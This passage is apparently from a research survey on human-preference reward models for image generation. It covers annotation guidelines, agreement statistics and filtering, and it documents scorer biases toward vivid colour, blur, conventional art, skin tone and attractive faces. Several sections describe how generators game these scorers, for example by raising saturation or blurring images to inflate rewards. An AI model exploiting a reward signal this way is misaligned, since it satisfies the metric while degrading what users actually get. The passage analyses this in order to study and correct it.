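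Half a point hardly matters when the predictor rates one ordinary picture, but it matters more when people search for high scores, because they can raise the score of almost any picture by adding a touch of fantasy. While choosing photographs for HPSv3, Ma and colleagues found that LAION's predictor had a similar bias, strongly favouring oil paintings. They trained a similar model on 20,000 newly annotated images and used that instead. This may have removed the preference for oil paintings, but it also introduced the taste of a new group of annotators.

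Some researchers now have more people rate fewer pictures. Computer Vision Center's *What makes an image beautiful* (2026) describes a dataset of 10,426 natural scenes with 100 ratings each, from a pool of about 10,000 people. That is 7% as many rated pictures as SAC, but about 34 times as many raters. The researchers chose scenes with little meaning because people often rate what a picture shows more than how it looks. The dataset should give a cleaner measure of visual taste, though for a narrow range of pictures.

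### Choices between images

Preference datasets avoid the problem of people using a rating scale differently, because raters choose between images instead of scoring them. The datasets differ in who made the choices, what those people were told and where the images came from.

| Dataset | Size | Who chose | Instructions | Agreement | Image sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick-a-Pic | 583,747 training choices, 37,523 prompts | 4,375 web-app users | Pick the preferred image or a tie | Outsiders matched the user 68.0% of the time | Stable Diffusion 2.1, Dreamlike Photoreal 2.0, Stable Diffusion XL variants |
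| ImageRewardDB | 136,892 pairs, 8,878 prompts | Annotators from a professional company | Rank images, usually putting fidelity and harmlessness before fit to the prompt | 65.3% between annotators | Stable Diffusion images that users had made |
| HPDv2 | 798,090 choices, 433,760 images | 50 contracted labellers, with 7 checkers | Rank images, putting looks before fit to the prompt | 78.1% between annotators, on the test set | Nine generators and real photographs |
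| HPDv3 | 1.17 million comparisons, 1.08 million images | Annotators who passed a test, and Midjourney users | Pick the preferred image, weighing detail, artistry and other qualities | 76.5% "convergence" | 16 generators and real photographs |

Pick-a-Pic is the only one of the four that consists entirely of choices by people who wanted the pictures for themselves. The user typed a prompt, saw two images and picked one or declared a tie. The app then kept replacing the rejected image with a new one until the user changed the prompt. Kirstain and colleagues recruited users through social media, required them to sign in and banned those who clicked implausibly fast. The dataset has since grown, and *FestDPO* (2026) reports that the second version has 851,293 pairs for 58,960 prompts.

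To estimate how predictable these choices were, Kirstain et al. asked friends and colleagues to guess which image the user had preferred. The guesses were right 68.0% of the time. The researchers attribute the errors to outsiders seeing the prompt but not the idea behind it. Someone who types "a dog in a garden" while thinking of their own terrier may reject a beautiful picture of a labrador, and the data doesn't record why. Such choices are mostly noise for a scorer that has to judge pictures for everyone.

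Pick-a-Pic's anonymous users also repeated some prompts many times. Wu and colleagues calculated that prompts occurring more than 50 times account for 34.9% of the examples but only 4.7% of the distinct prompts. A few popular requests could therefore dominate the training, so Kirstain and colleagues gave examples less weight the more often their prompt occurred. Pick-a-Pic does record which anonymous user made each choice, so researchers can study differences in taste. *Personalize at Test Time* (2026) fits a separate reward to each of the 631 users with the most choices. For HPDv2, Wu and colleagues didn't track who made which choice, so nobody can now separate one labeller's taste from another's.

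### Instructions as a source of bias

Hired annotators follow written rules, and a scorer trained on their choices learns those rules along with their taste. Xu and colleagues told annotators for ImageRewardDB that fidelity and harmlessness usually matter more than fit to the prompt. Under fidelity, their guide lists obvious mistakes such as a unicorn with several horns, but also a person eating noodles with their hands. Under harm, it includes pictures that cause "psychological discomfort". One prompt in the data is "monster peering out of a cave, dark lighting, horror, realistic". An annotator who follows the guide has a reason to rank a less frightening monster higher, even though the user asked for horror.

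Wu and colleagues gave similar advice for HPDv2. If one picture looks better and the other is badly distorted or blurred, the better-looking one should win even if it fits the prompt less well. In their example, the prompt is a cat with two horns, and a well-drawn cat with elf ears and no horns should rank above a picture with severe structural faults. Labellers should decide by the prompt only when two pictures look about equally good. Ma and colleagues told HPDv3 annotators to consider more than the match between text and image.

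These rules are sensible for someone who has to pick the better of two flawed pictures, but they mean that a scorer that puts looks ahead of the prompt has learned its task correctly. This helps explain why the LAION predictor did so well on the HPDv2 test set without seeing any prompts. Hiring more labellers under the same instructions wouldn't change that ordering, because they would all apply the same rules.

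Developers' own preferences can also enter through hiring and testing. Xu and colleagues rejected candidate annotators who scored low on agreement with the researchers and with other annotators. They then built the test set from 466 prompts whose annotators agreed with the researchers more than others did. ImageReward's published accuracy of 65.1% therefore measures how well it predicts the choices of people who tend to judge images as its developers do.

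### How often people agree

The agreement rates in the table aren't directly comparable. Because of ties, guessing scores 56.8% on Pick-a-Pic but only 50% on ImageRewardDB and HPDv2. On a scale where guessing is 0 and perfect agreement is 100, Pick-a-Pic scores 26, ImageRewardDB 31 and HPDv2 56. The "convergence" that Ma and colleagues report for HPDv3 is a different measure, and they report only 59.9% for HPDv2 on it.

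HPDv2's high agreement rate comes largely from weak generators in its test set. Labellers agreed 93.1% of the time when they compared Stable Diffusion 2.0 with GLIDE, an older generator whose pictures were usually worse. But GLIDE isn't in the training set. Among the four generators that are, agreement ranges from 62.1% to 66.0% and averages 65%, about the same as for ImageRewardDB. Each training choice in HPDv2 also comes from just one labeller.

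An agreement rate gives an idea of how many labels are wrong, in the sense that most people would have chosen the other picture. Suppose every labeller picks the more popular image with probability q. Two labellers agree if both pick it or if neither does, so

agreement = q² + (1 − q)²

An agreement rate of 65% gives a q of about 0.77, which means that nearly a quarter of the training choices in HPDv2 go against the majority. The formula assumes that all pairs are equally hard, which isn't true, but it gives a reasonable estimate for the test set. There, the agreement rate of 78.1% predicts that a single labeller matches the majority 87% of the time, and Wu and colleagues found that a single labeller matched the averaged ranking 85.0% of the time.

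Training can also remove much of this noise. HPSv2 reached 83.3% on the same test set, higher than the rate at which two labellers agree and only a little below the 85.0%. Wu and colleagues explain that the scorer learns from many people, so it approaches their average preference, which predicts the next person's choice better than any one individual's preference does. Similarly, PickScore reached 70.5%, compared with 68.0% for the researchers' friends and colleagues.

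As with SAC, though, the average covers few people. Fifty labellers made the 645,090 training choices in HPDv2, or about 12,900 each. Most of the full team of 57 were between 25 and 35 years old, and Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the dataset may reflect the team's biases. High accuracy on the test set can't rule out those biases if the same team labelled it.

### Filtering for agreement

Ma and colleagues tried to get cleaner labels for HPDv3 by selecting both the annotators and the pairs. They first had 20 professional artists judge 600 pairs, with 80% agreement. Prospective annotators then had to match the reference answers on at least 16 of 20 pairs from this set. Between 9 and 19 of those who passed judged each pair, and only pairs with very high agreement went into the training data.

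Ma and colleagues don't make clear how strict this last step was. They give the cut-off as 90% agreement in some places and 95% confidence in others. In one of their examples, 8 votes out of 9 count as a confidence of 0.98. This fits a statistical test, since the chance of at least 8 heads in 9 coin flips is 2%, and under such a test 14 votes out of 19 would be enough to reach 95%. In their other example, 94.7% of the votes count as 0.95, which looks like a simple share of the votes. All 19 would then probably have to agree.

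The case for filtering is that it removes mistakes. If each annotator picks the more popular image 77% of the time, as estimated for HPDv2, a single label is wrong in 23% of cases, but the majority of nine annotators is wrong in only about 3%. Requiring a large majority lowers the error rate further. When Ma and colleagues trained HPSv3 on HPDv2 alone, it predicted 66.6% of the choices in the HPDv3 test set, compared with 76.9% after training on the full mixture. The new data help, but this comparison doesn't show how much of the gain comes from filtering, because the full mixture also contains pictures from newer generators.

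*Position* (Guo, Qian and colleagues, 2026) argues against the filter because it discards disagreement, which is where a taste for unconventional pictures would show up. The entry test also can't distinguish careless annotators from people with different taste. Someone who agrees with the artists on 80% of pairs passes it 63% of the time, but someone who agrees on 60% passes 5% of the time, whether the cause is inattention or a preference for blurry, badly lit photographs.

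Besides ignoring minorities, the filter makes majorities look much larger than they are. Suppose 70% of people prefer a clean photograph to a grainy one and 30% prefer the grainy one. Nine people judge each pair, and the filter keeps a pair only if at least eight of them agree. It keeps about 20% of the pairs with the clean photograph preferred and 0.04% with the grainy one preferred, which turns a 7 to 3 preference into about 450 to 1.

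The pairwise loss turns these odds into a difference in scores. A scorer trained on unfiltered choices would fit them best by scoring the clean photograph 0.85 points higher, because σ(0.85) is about 0.7. On the filtered choices, the best difference is about 6.1 points, because the filter removes label noise that would have kept it smaller. A mild preference in the population thus becomes a strong one in the scorer, and a generator trained on that score gets a much larger reward for removing grain, including from pictures where the user wanted it.

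This calculation exaggerates the effect on HPSv3, because much of its training data didn't go through the filter. A breakdown by Ma and colleagues shows that pairs above the 95% cut-off make up 652,000 of about 1.52 million, or 43%, although Guo and colleagues write that only such pairs were used. Another 350,000 come from Pick-a-Pic, 120,000 from ImageRewardDB and 150,000 from Midjourney users. The remaining 250,000 are HPDv2 pairs selected by a separate model trained on a small set of hand-picked examples. The training data therefore still contains plenty of disagreement, though mostly about pictures from older generators.

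In the successor dataset, HPDv3++, models play a larger part in determining which human choices count. *HPSv3++* describes generating six images per prompt with Qwen-Image, a more recent generator, and asking annotators to judge looks and fit to the prompt separately. Using a single generator has the advantage of matching best-of-n selection and reward training, where a scorer has to compare pictures from the same generator. In HPDv2, the two pictures in a pair always came from different sources, so a scorer could do well just by recognising the better generator.

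After the annotation, the developers ran HPSv3 and a general vision-language model on the same pairs and discarded any human choice that differed from both models' choices. This reduced the judgements of looks from about 164,000 to 117,000 and those of prompt fit from 145,000 to 95,000, a loss of nearly a third overall. Many of the discarded choices were probably mistakes. But if both models overrate a certain kind of picture, this filtering removes the human choices that would have corrected the error.

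## Biases in colour, lighting, style and composition

If a scorer has learned its raters' taste, the pictures it scores highly should reflect that taste. Researchers have looked for it by scoring large art collections, comparing what different scorers choose from the same candidates, and editing one property of a picture and scoring it again. Scoring a collection shows how a bias appears across a wide range of pictures, but not which property caused a picture's score. Edits can isolate the cause, but only for properties that someone thought to change.

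### Scoring existing art

Taylor and colleagues ran the LAION predictor on 249,351 public-domain images from the Metropolitan Museum of Art in New York and 81,444 images from WikiArt, an online encyclopedia of art. The WikiArt images are mostly of works by western artists of the mid-1800s to mid-1900s. The researchers then compared the images scoring above and below 6.5, the usual threshold for high quality.

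Only 177 museum images, about 1 in 1,400, scored 6.5 or higher. They were 72 oil paintings, 60 Japanese woodblock prints, 26 watercolours, 15 photographs and four other works. The printmakers Hokusai and Hiroshige made 55 of the 177.

| Museum department | Images | Median score | Images at 6.5 or above |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Paintings | 2,289 | 5.73 | 35 |
| Photographs | 6,685 | 5.40 | 15 |
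| Drawings and Prints | 60,889 | 5.06 | 13 |
| Asian Art | 30,597 | 4.93 | 60 |
| The American Wing | 12,292 | 4.86 | 49 |
| European Sculpture and Decorative Arts | 37,709 | 4.72 | 1 |
| Egyptian Art | 13,269 | 4.65 | 0 |
| Greek and Roman Art | 30,011 | 4.29 | 0 |

No African, Oceanian, Egyptian, Islamic or ancient West Asian work passed. Taylor and colleagues conclude that the predictor favours western and Japanese art, but they add that a preference for flat, figurative pictures may explain part of the gap. The table supports that caution, since the departments near the bottom hold mainly objects such as vases and statues, and European objects did hardly better than Egyptian ones. A filter set at 6.5 removes nearly all of this art whatever the cause, but the museum scores don't distinguish a bias against a culture from a bias against photographs of objects.

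WikiArt makes for a cleaner comparison because it consists mostly of paintings.

| WikiArt group | Images | Median score | Share at 6.5 or above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cityscapes | 4,602 | 5.97 | 11.7% |
| Portraits | 14,112 | 5.90 | 4.9% |
| Landscapes | 13,358 | 5.87 | 3.8% |
| Abstract paintings | 4,968 | 4.94 | 0% |
| Realism | 10,733 | 5.87 | 5.9% |
| Impressionism | 13,060 | 5.89 | 4.9% |
| Cubism | 2,235 | 5.50 | 0.5% |
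| Pop Art | 1,483 | 5.05 | 0.1% |

Cityscapes, portraits and landscapes make up 39% of the collection but 73% of the images that scored above 6.5. No abstract painting scored 6 or higher. The differences between artists are larger. The predictor passed 208 of 214 works by Edouard Cortès and 168 of 170 by Antoine Blanchard, both French painters of city streets. It passed 1 of 762 works by Picasso and none of the 479 by Dalí or the 107 by Warhol.

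Cortès and Blanchard may also account for most of the advantage of cityscapes. Their work makes up half a percent of WikiArt but about 16% of the images above the threshold (376 images). If WikiArt classes nearly all of their work as cityscapes, only about 4% of the remaining cityscapes pass, roughly the same share as for landscapes. The predictor would then be giving unusually high scores to one way of painting streets rather than to street scenes in general.

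The predictor's scores for LAION's own web images fit the same pattern. Among images scoring at least 4.5, most of the top sources are online shops, stock-photo agencies and web hosts. Above 6.5, sites where independent artists and photographers show or sell their work, such as DeviantArt, Redbubble and 500px, become much more prominent. Taylor and colleagues looked at 97 images sampled from all three collections. All 27 that scored 6.5 or more showed nature, cities or people, while half of the 40 that scored below 5.5 showed inanimate objects.

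These results describe what a filter keeps, but they don't show that the predictor is wrong about popular taste, because nobody collected public ratings of the same artworks. LAION built the predictor to estimate how much people like a picture, not how important it is in art history, and many people probably prefer Cortès's street scenes to Warhol's soup cans.

Guo and colleagues report that HPSv3, a newer scorer, gave Edvard Munch's *The Scream* 5.23, while typical AI-generated images made to look attractive can reach 10 to 15. This gap is also poor evidence of bias, because HPSv3's scores for different prompts aren't comparable. The paper's tests of images that match deliberately unattractive prompts are better evidence because they keep the prompt the same.

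### Comparing what scorers choose

*Follow-Your-Preference++* compares nine scorers on the same candidate images for inpainting, in which a generator fills in a missing part of a picture. For each masked picture and prompt, the generator made 16 versions. A scorer picked the best and the worst, and the researchers trained the generator to favour images like the best one. They repeated this for every scorer with two generators, BrushNet and FLUX.1 Fill. Because the scorers judged the same candidates, differences between the trained versions of each generator should reflect differences between the scorers' choices.

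The conference version of *Follow-Your-Preference++* reported, based on sample images, that generators trained on HPSv2's choices made bright pictures with busy compositions and vivid colours, while those trained on PickScore's choices made dimmer, simpler and more muted ones. For the later version, the researchers asked GPT-4, an older OpenAI model, to rate the images' brightness, composition and colour. They included an "averaged scorer", which combines the rankings of all nine scorers.

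| Generator | Scorer that chose the training images | Brightness | Composition | Colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BrushNet | HPSv2 | 79.2 | 83.0 | 81.3 |
| BrushNet | Averaged scorer | 78.2 | 80.9 | 78.5 |
| BrushNet | PickScore | 73.5 | 75.0 | 70.6 |
| FLUX.1 Fill | HPSv2 | 76.6 | 74.5 | 71.0 |
| FLUX.1 Fill | Averaged scorer | 76.4 | 74.1 | 70.5 |
| FLUX.1 Fill | PickScore | 76.1 | 73.5 | 69.8 |

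The order is the same in every column, but the gaps between HPSv2 and PickScore are 6 to 11 points for BrushNet and about 1 point or less for FLUX.1 Fill. Ratings of the same properties by Qwen3-VL, an open vision-language model, gave the same order with smaller gaps, at most 3 points for BrushNet and 0.4 for FLUX.1 Fill.

The table also lacks ratings for the generators before training, so it shows that training with HPSv2 produces brighter pictures than training with PickScore, but not whether PickScore darkens pictures or brightens them less. In other experiments from the same project, the researchers trained BrushNet with adjustments 100 times larger for HPSv2 than for PickScore. If the rated generators used those settings, some of the large BrushNet gap comes from how much training changed each generator rather than from the scorers' biases.

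To find where the difference came from, the researchers had GPT-4 rate 1,000 pairs from each scorer's training data. In HPDv2, which trained HPSv2, the preferred images scored on average 1.4 points higher than the rejected ones for brightness, 3.6 higher for composition and 4.1 higher for colour. In Pick-a-Pic, which trained PickScore, the differences were 0.0, 0.2 and −0.2. The researchers say these results explain the scorers' opposite biases. They do explain HPSv2's, but Pick-a-Pic looks neutral, which wouldn't explain why a scorer would favour dim or muted pictures. The simplest reading is that HPSv2 has a clear bias towards vivid images and PickScore has little or no bias either way.

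HPDv2's raters may not have cared much about colour. If the better generators in its image pairs also made more vivid pictures, the preferred images would be more vivid even if raters chose them for other reasons.

### How far to trust the judge

GPT-4's ratings are useful only if it judges images accurately. The researchers checked it against volunteers on 500 pairs of inpainted pictures. It agreed with them in 86% of cases, only modestly more than HPSv2 (82%) and PickScore (80%), the scorers it was supposed to judge. The volunteers' choices were about which picture was better overall, so the check doesn't show whether GPT-4 can rate brightness or composition accurately. A short program could have measured brightness and colour saturation directly from the pixels.

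Newer judges also have visual biases. *Do MLLM Judges Judge the Edit?* (2026) tested whether superficial changes to a picture affect the ratings that vision-language models give to image edits. On a scale from 1 to 10, changing only the brightness lowered the average rating from GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5, Kimi K2.5 and Qwen3.5 by 0.22 to 0.25 points, and changing the saturation lowered it by 0.07 to 0.17. These effects are small, but many of the differences between scorers that such judges have to detect are small too.

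*Enhancing Reward Models for High-quality Image Generation* (2025) matches the inpainting study on colour but not on detail. It reports that optimising images for HPSv2 mostly changed their tone and added little detail, while optimising for PickScore added detail but distorted style and colour. In the inpainting study, HPSv2 produced the detailed pictures. The two studies used different generators and methods, and the 2025 paper was written to introduce a competing scorer, so neither settles whether HPSv2 adds detail. The evidence that HPSv2 affects colour is much stronger than the evidence about composition.

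### What averaging the scorers did

The averaged scorer in the inpainting study averages ranks instead of raw scores. Each of the nine scorers ranks the 16 candidates, and the candidate with the best average rank becomes the preferred training image. A rank depends only on how many rivals a candidate beats, so a scorer with a wide range of scores, such as HPSv3, can't outweigh one whose scores lie close together.

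GPT-4 then marked the trained generators out of 100, with 40 points for looks, 30 for coherent structure and 30 for fit to the prompt. The marks below are for BrushBench, one of two test sets.

| Scorer that chose the training images | BrushNet | FLUX.1 Fill |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 79.4 | 83.9 |
| HPSv2 | 79.9 | 84.7 |
| PickScore | 82.7 | 84.2 |
| Averaged scorer | 82.2 | 84.6 |

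PickScore was the better choice for BrushNet, which already made vibrant pictures. HPSv2 made them even more vibrant, and the researchers found the light excessive and the colours unnatural. HPSv2 did slightly better with FLUX.1 Fill, which makes plainer pictures. A scorer's bias can therefore be useful when it corrects a generator's opposite fault. But repeated GPT-4 marks for the same generator varied by about 0.4 points, so the order of the three scorers for FLUX.1 Fill could easily be due to chance.

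The averaged scorer never came first in GPT-4's marks on either test set, but it did well on BrushBench with both generators, so a developer wouldn't have to know in advance which bias suits which generator. It also held up better as training grew. When the researchers gave HPSv2 more candidates to choose from, or trained on more of its choices, the generators' scores from HPSv2, PickScore, ImageReward and an aesthetic predictor kept rising, but GPT-4's marks fell in the later stages.

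For BrushNet, the averaged scorer's ratings for brightness, composition and colour all lie about three quarters or more of the way from PickScore's to HPSv2's. Differences in training settings could contribute, but this is also what we would expect if most of the nine scorers give higher scores to vivid, busy pictures and PickScore is the exception.

In the later version of the study, the researchers concluded that generators still gamed the averaged scorer. They retrained FLUX.1 Fill with CaPO, an existing method that trains a generator on how much better one image is than another, not just on which is better. The model's scores fell on eight of the nine scorers, but its mark from GPT-4 rose by 0.9 points. This suggests that the model's earlier version had earned part of its high scores in ways that didn't improve its mark from GPT-4.

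The researchers then combined CaPO with their own rank-based scores. GPT-4's marks were about as high as with CaPO alone, but the combination amplified the scorers' shared biases. To offset this, the researchers gave more weight to two scorers they had earlier found unreliable as evaluators. In another variant, they weighted each scorer by the mark GPT-4 had given to the generator trained on its choices, which raised FLUX.1 Fill's mark from 87.6 to 89.2 under tuned settings. GPT-4 supplied both the weights and the final marks, so part of this gain may come from fitting the mixture to GPT-4's preferences.

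### Changing one image at a time

A trained generator can change colour, detail and subject at once. An edit to a single picture is much easier to interpret because everything else stays the same.

*Guidance Matters* (2026) varied the saturation of 20 real photographs and checked whether their scores rose with it. Scores rose significantly for 14 of the 20 photographs under HPSv2, and also for 14 under ImageReward. Chance alone would have produced at most one. The test doesn't depend on GPT-4 or any image generator, so it is the clearest evidence that HPSv2 rewards vivid colour for its own sake. It also shows that ImageReward has the same bias.

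The researchers ran the test because of guidance, a common setting in image generators. At each step, the generator predicts what to remove from the noisy image, once with the prompt and once without it, and guidance multiplies the difference between the two predictions. More guidance makes an image follow its prompt more closely, but too much makes the colours harsh and adds visible faults. For the prompt "An astronaut riding a horse", raising guidance from 5.5 to 20 in Stable Diffusion XL (SDXL) increased the HPSv2 score from 31.5 to 32.6, even though the picture had started to get worse. ImageReward's average score also rose with guidance over this range, while PickScore's and the aesthetic predictor's did not keep rising. HPSv3 showed the same weakness as HPSv2.

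Higher scores under stronger guidance don't prove a colour bias, because stronger guidance also makes an image fit its prompt more closely, which should raise a preference scorer's output. The saturation test avoids this problem. But people tend to like colourful pictures, so some reward for saturation may be accurate. Without human ratings of the edited photographs, the test can't show at what point the scorers reward saturation too much.

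*Fidelity Preference, Not Demographic Preference* (Xu, 2026) tested four scorers on more varied edits. The main test used 210 photographs of real faces. Xu made the skin 5, 10 or 15 points darker or lighter, on a scale where black is 0 and white is 100, and left the other pixels unchanged apart from a soft transition at the edge of the skin. With the original, this gave seven versions of each face, or 1,470 images. Three of the scorers, PickScore, HPSv2 and ImageReward, also need a prompt, and Xu always used "a photo".

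The LAION predictor and PickScore gave the original image the highest score, or close to it, and gave lower scores when the skin was made lighter or darker. A scorer biased towards light skin should instead give higher scores as the skin gets lighter. Xu calls the observed pattern a preference for fidelity, meaning closeness to the original image.

The pattern might still be related to skin, so Xu made three control edits to the same faces. One applied the same lightness changes to everything except the skin, another rotated all hues by up to 30 degrees, and the last blurred the whole image. The table gives the average loss in score from editing in either direction. A negative number means the edited images scored higher than the originals.

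| Scorer | Skin lightness | Background lightness | Hue | Blur |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAION predictor | 0.074 | 0.060 | 0.032 | 0.436 |
| PickScore | 0.088 | 0.108 | 0.095 | −0.354 |
| ImageReward | 0.012 (not significant) | 0.010 (not significant) | −0.040 | 0.162 |
| HPSv2 | −0.0008 | −0.0020 | −0.0039 | −0.0132 |

For the LAION predictor and PickScore, changing the background lowered the score about as much as changing the skin, so the penalty isn't specific to skin. But only the LAION predictor penalised all four edits, and it penalised blur about six times as much as a change in skin lightness. PickScore rewarded strong blur, and ImageReward rewarded rotated hues.

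Some of the penalties may be justified. Lightening a face without changing the light around it can look wrong, and people would probably mark that down too. Nobody rated the edited faces, so the audit measures how sensitive the scorers are to the edits, not how often their scores are wrong. PickScore's reward for blur is the hardest to defend, since few people would choose a visibly softened portrait over a sharp one, and it is easy to exploit because anyone can blur an image. PickScore's training on only generated images can't fully explain this reward, because ImageReward was also trained only on generated images and it penalises blur.

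Xu probably made a mistake about units in describing HPSv2 as practically insensitive to these edits. Xu's figures look like raw similarities, which benchmarks usually multiply by 100. On that scale, blur would raise HPSv2's score by about 1.3 points, which is large given that the best and worst generators' averages are only about 5 points apart.

A comparison that doesn't depend on units supports the same conclusion. The effect of blur on HPSv2 is about 16 times its margin of error, compared with 14 times for PickScore. HPSv2 therefore reacted to blur about as consistently as PickScore did, and both favoured the edited images. HPSv2 also consistently favoured the images with edited hue.

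Xu's attempt to repeat the test with body shape shows how an edit can confound the results. Xu stretched or squeezed the torsos in 54 generated pictures by up to 20%, and the LAION predictor, PickScore and ImageReward all scored the originals highest. This could reflect a preference for average builds or a response to the distortion that stretching causes. Scores fell as the distortion grew, with a correlation of −0.40. Scores had almost no correlation with measured body width, but this is weak evidence because the measure of width barely responded to the stretching. Xu therefore draws no conclusion about body shape.

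### Real faces and generated faces

Xu also changed skin lightness in 54 faces generated by SDXL. The LAION predictor scored darker versions higher and lighter versions lower across the whole range. Xu's measure of this imbalance, which is negative when the predictor favours darker skin, was −0.211 for the generated faces and +0.032 for the real ones.

Selection increased the contrast. Xu simulated best-of-4 selection and measured how much skin tone in the winning images differed from skin tone in randomly chosen ones. The measure was the individual typology angle, which comes from dermatology and is higher for lighter skin.

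| Scorer | Shift on generated faces | Shift on real faces |
|---|---|---|
| LAION predictor | −26.1° | +0.2° (not significant) |
| HPSv2 | −14.3° | +4.3° |
| PickScore | −5.2° | −3.2° |
| ImageReward | −0.2° (not significant) | −1.3° (not significant) |

A shift of 26 degrees is about one step on the six-step Fitzpatrick scale of skin types. The effect on selection disappears on real photographs, so testing only generated faces would have led to the conclusion that the LAION predictor strongly prefers darker skin and that selection makes this much worse.

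Xu's explanation is that SDXL changes other things, possibly the lighting or composition, when it draws people with different skin tones, and that these changes may affect the score. This could explain the best-of-4 result, which compares different pictures. It doesn't explain why darkening the skin in a single generated picture raised its score, because nothing else in that picture changed. SDXL may tend to light faces too brightly for the highest scores, in which case darkening the skin would help, but Xu didn't test this.

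An audit that uses only generated images therefore measures a scorer and a generator together, and its result may not hold for photographs or for another generator. A developer who filters photographs for a training set needs to know how the scorer treats photographs. The audit is still useful to developers who apply the same scorer to the same generator's images. For example, using the LAION predictor to choose among SDXL portraits like Xu's will shift the selection towards darker skin, whatever the cause.

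The results for the other scorers make it harder to generalize. On real faces, PickScore's shift shrank but kept its direction, while HPSv2's reversed. After Xu corrected for the number of tests, HPSv2 was also the only scorer whose response differed reliably between the seven population groups in the photographs, which is further reason to doubt that HPSv2 barely reacts. But with only 30 faces per group, the test could easily have missed differences in the other three scorers.

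### Photorealism or beauty

Taylor and colleagues argue that the LAION predictor is better described as a measure of photorealism than of aesthetic quality. Both its low scores for abstract, Cubist and Pop Art works and the large share of photographs in its training data support this. Xu sees the penalties for edited faces as independent support, but a predictor that prefers unedited photographs to edited ones doesn't necessarily prefer photographs to other kinds of picture. Xu tested no paintings, so the predictor might penalise a blurred watercolour just as much as a blurred photograph.

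Several of the museum results are hard to explain if the predictor measures photorealism:

- About a third of the 177 top images are Japanese woodblock prints, which use outlines and areas of flat colour.
- Impressionist paintings have a slightly higher median score than Realist ones, 5.89 against 5.87.
- European paintings passed the threshold about seven times as often as the museum's photographs did, although faded or monochrome prints may account for some of this.
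- The museum's pictures of Greek and Roman objects have the lowest median of any department. A photograph of a vase is as realistic as a picture can be.

Ma and colleagues observed that the predictor strongly favours oil paintings, which is also evidence against a bias towards photorealism. The high-scoring images all show a recognisable scene of a popular subject, whether photographed, painted or printed. "Conventional pictorial appeal" is a vaguer label than "photorealism", but it fits the woodblock prints and the vases better.

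This may be close to what the average rater finds beautiful. To find out, researchers could ask a broad sample of people to rate the same scenes as photographs, Impressionist paintings and woodblock prints, then compare the ratings with the predictor's scores. If people liked the painted versions as much as the photographs but the predictor scored them lower, that would be good evidence for a bias towards photorealism. The existing audits can't provide this evidence because they vary subject and style together.

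### Why opposite biases don't protect a scorer

HPSv2 and PickScore respond differently to vivid colour, but a generator can game either one. It can raise its HPSv2 score by increasing the saturation, and its PickScore by blurring the picture. If the generator receives only one of these scores, it isn't penalised for changes that would lower the other.

Using both scorers removes a bias only where their errors cancel. Let q be the part of quality that both scorers measure correctly, and v the picture's vividness. If one scorer returns q + v and the other q − v, their average is q, and making the picture more vivid doesn't raise it. But if the second scorer is neutral about colour, as PickScore's training data suggest, the average is q + v/2, so oversaturating the picture still raises the score, by half as much as with the first scorer alone.

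Averaging scorers doesn't cancel errors that run in the same direction. HPSv2 and PickScore both gave higher scores to Xu's blurred faces, so averaging them would still reward blur. Adding the LAION predictor or ImageReward would counteract this, since both penalise blur. No scorer provides a similar correction for distorted structure, which *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* identifies as a fault that scorers fail to detect even when their other biases differ.

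## Biases in how people and faces are scored

A scorer that responds to colour and style can also respond to who is in the picture. The best-documented case is a preference for attractive faces. One research team traced this preference from human raters to the scorers, and then to the images that generators make.

### Attractive faces and the people who rate them

Mannering, Huang and Prügel-Bennett (2026), in *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards*, asked people to rank faces in 20 sets of four and analysed the answers of 47 participants. They told everyone that all the faces were AI-generated, but half were real photographs from CelebA-HQ, a collection of celebrity portraits. Some participants ranked the faces by "image fidelity/quality" and others by "aesthetic preference". The participants then rated each face's attractiveness from 0 to 100.

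The deception allowed a cleaner comparison. Each set contained two real photographs, and since neither had a generator's faults, image quality gave participants little reason to rank one above the other. They still tended to rank the face they found more attractive higher, whether asked about fidelity (p = 0.0018) or aesthetic preference (p = 0.0006). The tendency was stronger for aesthetic preference (p = 0.028), so asking about fidelity instead reduced the bias but did not remove it.

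These p-values show that the effect is unlikely to be due to chance, but they don't measure its size. Participants rated attractiveness after ranking the faces, so putting a face first may have led some to rate it as more attractive.

To see how this could affect a leaderboard, the researchers used the rankings to simulate contests scored with Elo ratings, the system used in chess. When they matched less attractive real photographs (average rating 34) against more attractive generated faces (68), the generated faces finished 124 points ahead, equivalent to winning about 67% of comparisons. When the real faces were more attractive (64 against 54), they led by only 12 points, or about 52% of comparisons. The researchers chose these match-ups to demonstrate a vulnerability, so the results don't measure how distorted existing leaderboards are. But developers have begun to train scorers on leaderboard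 votes, and a scorer can learn any such bias from them.

### Which scorers learned the preference

Mannering and colleagues then took 100 CelebA-HQ portraits and used an image-editing network to change 40 attributes one at a time, such as hair colour, age or attractiveness. They edited each attribute four times per portrait, at random strengths, which gave 16,000 images. Each scorer that needs a prompt received "a photo of a face". The table shows which edits correlated most strongly with the score.

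| Scorer | Strongest correlate | Second strongest |
|---|---|---|
| HPSv2.1 | Attractive (0.68) | Chubby (−0.58) |
| PickScore | Attractive (0.64) | Young (0.56) |
| HPSv3 | Attractive (0.52) | Oval face (0.47) |
| MPS | Attractive (0.49) | Pointy nose (0.49) |
| ImageReward | Narrow eyes (−0.39) | Wearing necklace (−0.34) |
| LAION predictor | Blond hair (0.37) | Pointy nose (0.35) |
| CLIP | Heavy makeup (−0.33) | Bushy eyebrows (0.33) |

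PickScore, HPSv2.1 and MPS all started from a version of CLIP, which doesn't show the pattern, so they probably learned it from people's choices. The LAION predictor's head also learned from human ratings, although Mannering and colleagues treat the predictor as another control that didn't learn from human preferences. Its result suggests that not every collection of human judgements produces a strong preference for attractive faces.

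ImageReward is the exception among the preference scorers. Attractiveness came fourth, with a correlation of 0.30, and the link disappeared when a language model wrote a detailed caption for each face. For the other scorers, detailed captions tended to weaken the link but didn't remove it. ImageReward's annotators were told to put fidelity ahead of personal taste, which fits the wording effect in the user study. But ImageReward also has a different encoder, so the instructions may not be the reason.

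An edit meant to make a face more attractive may also smooth the skin or change the image quality. The researchers therefore also checked HPSv3 on unedited photographs, because it was the only preference scorer they tested that was trained on real photographs. Its scores correlated at 0.35 with attractiveness labels on both CelebA-HQ and SCUT-FBP5500, a collection of faces with beauty ratings. Among CelebA-HQ's 40 attributes, attractiveness was also the best predictor of the score. This test has a different weakness, since attractive people may simply have better photographs, but both tests link attractiveness to higher scores.

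### Optimising an unattractive face

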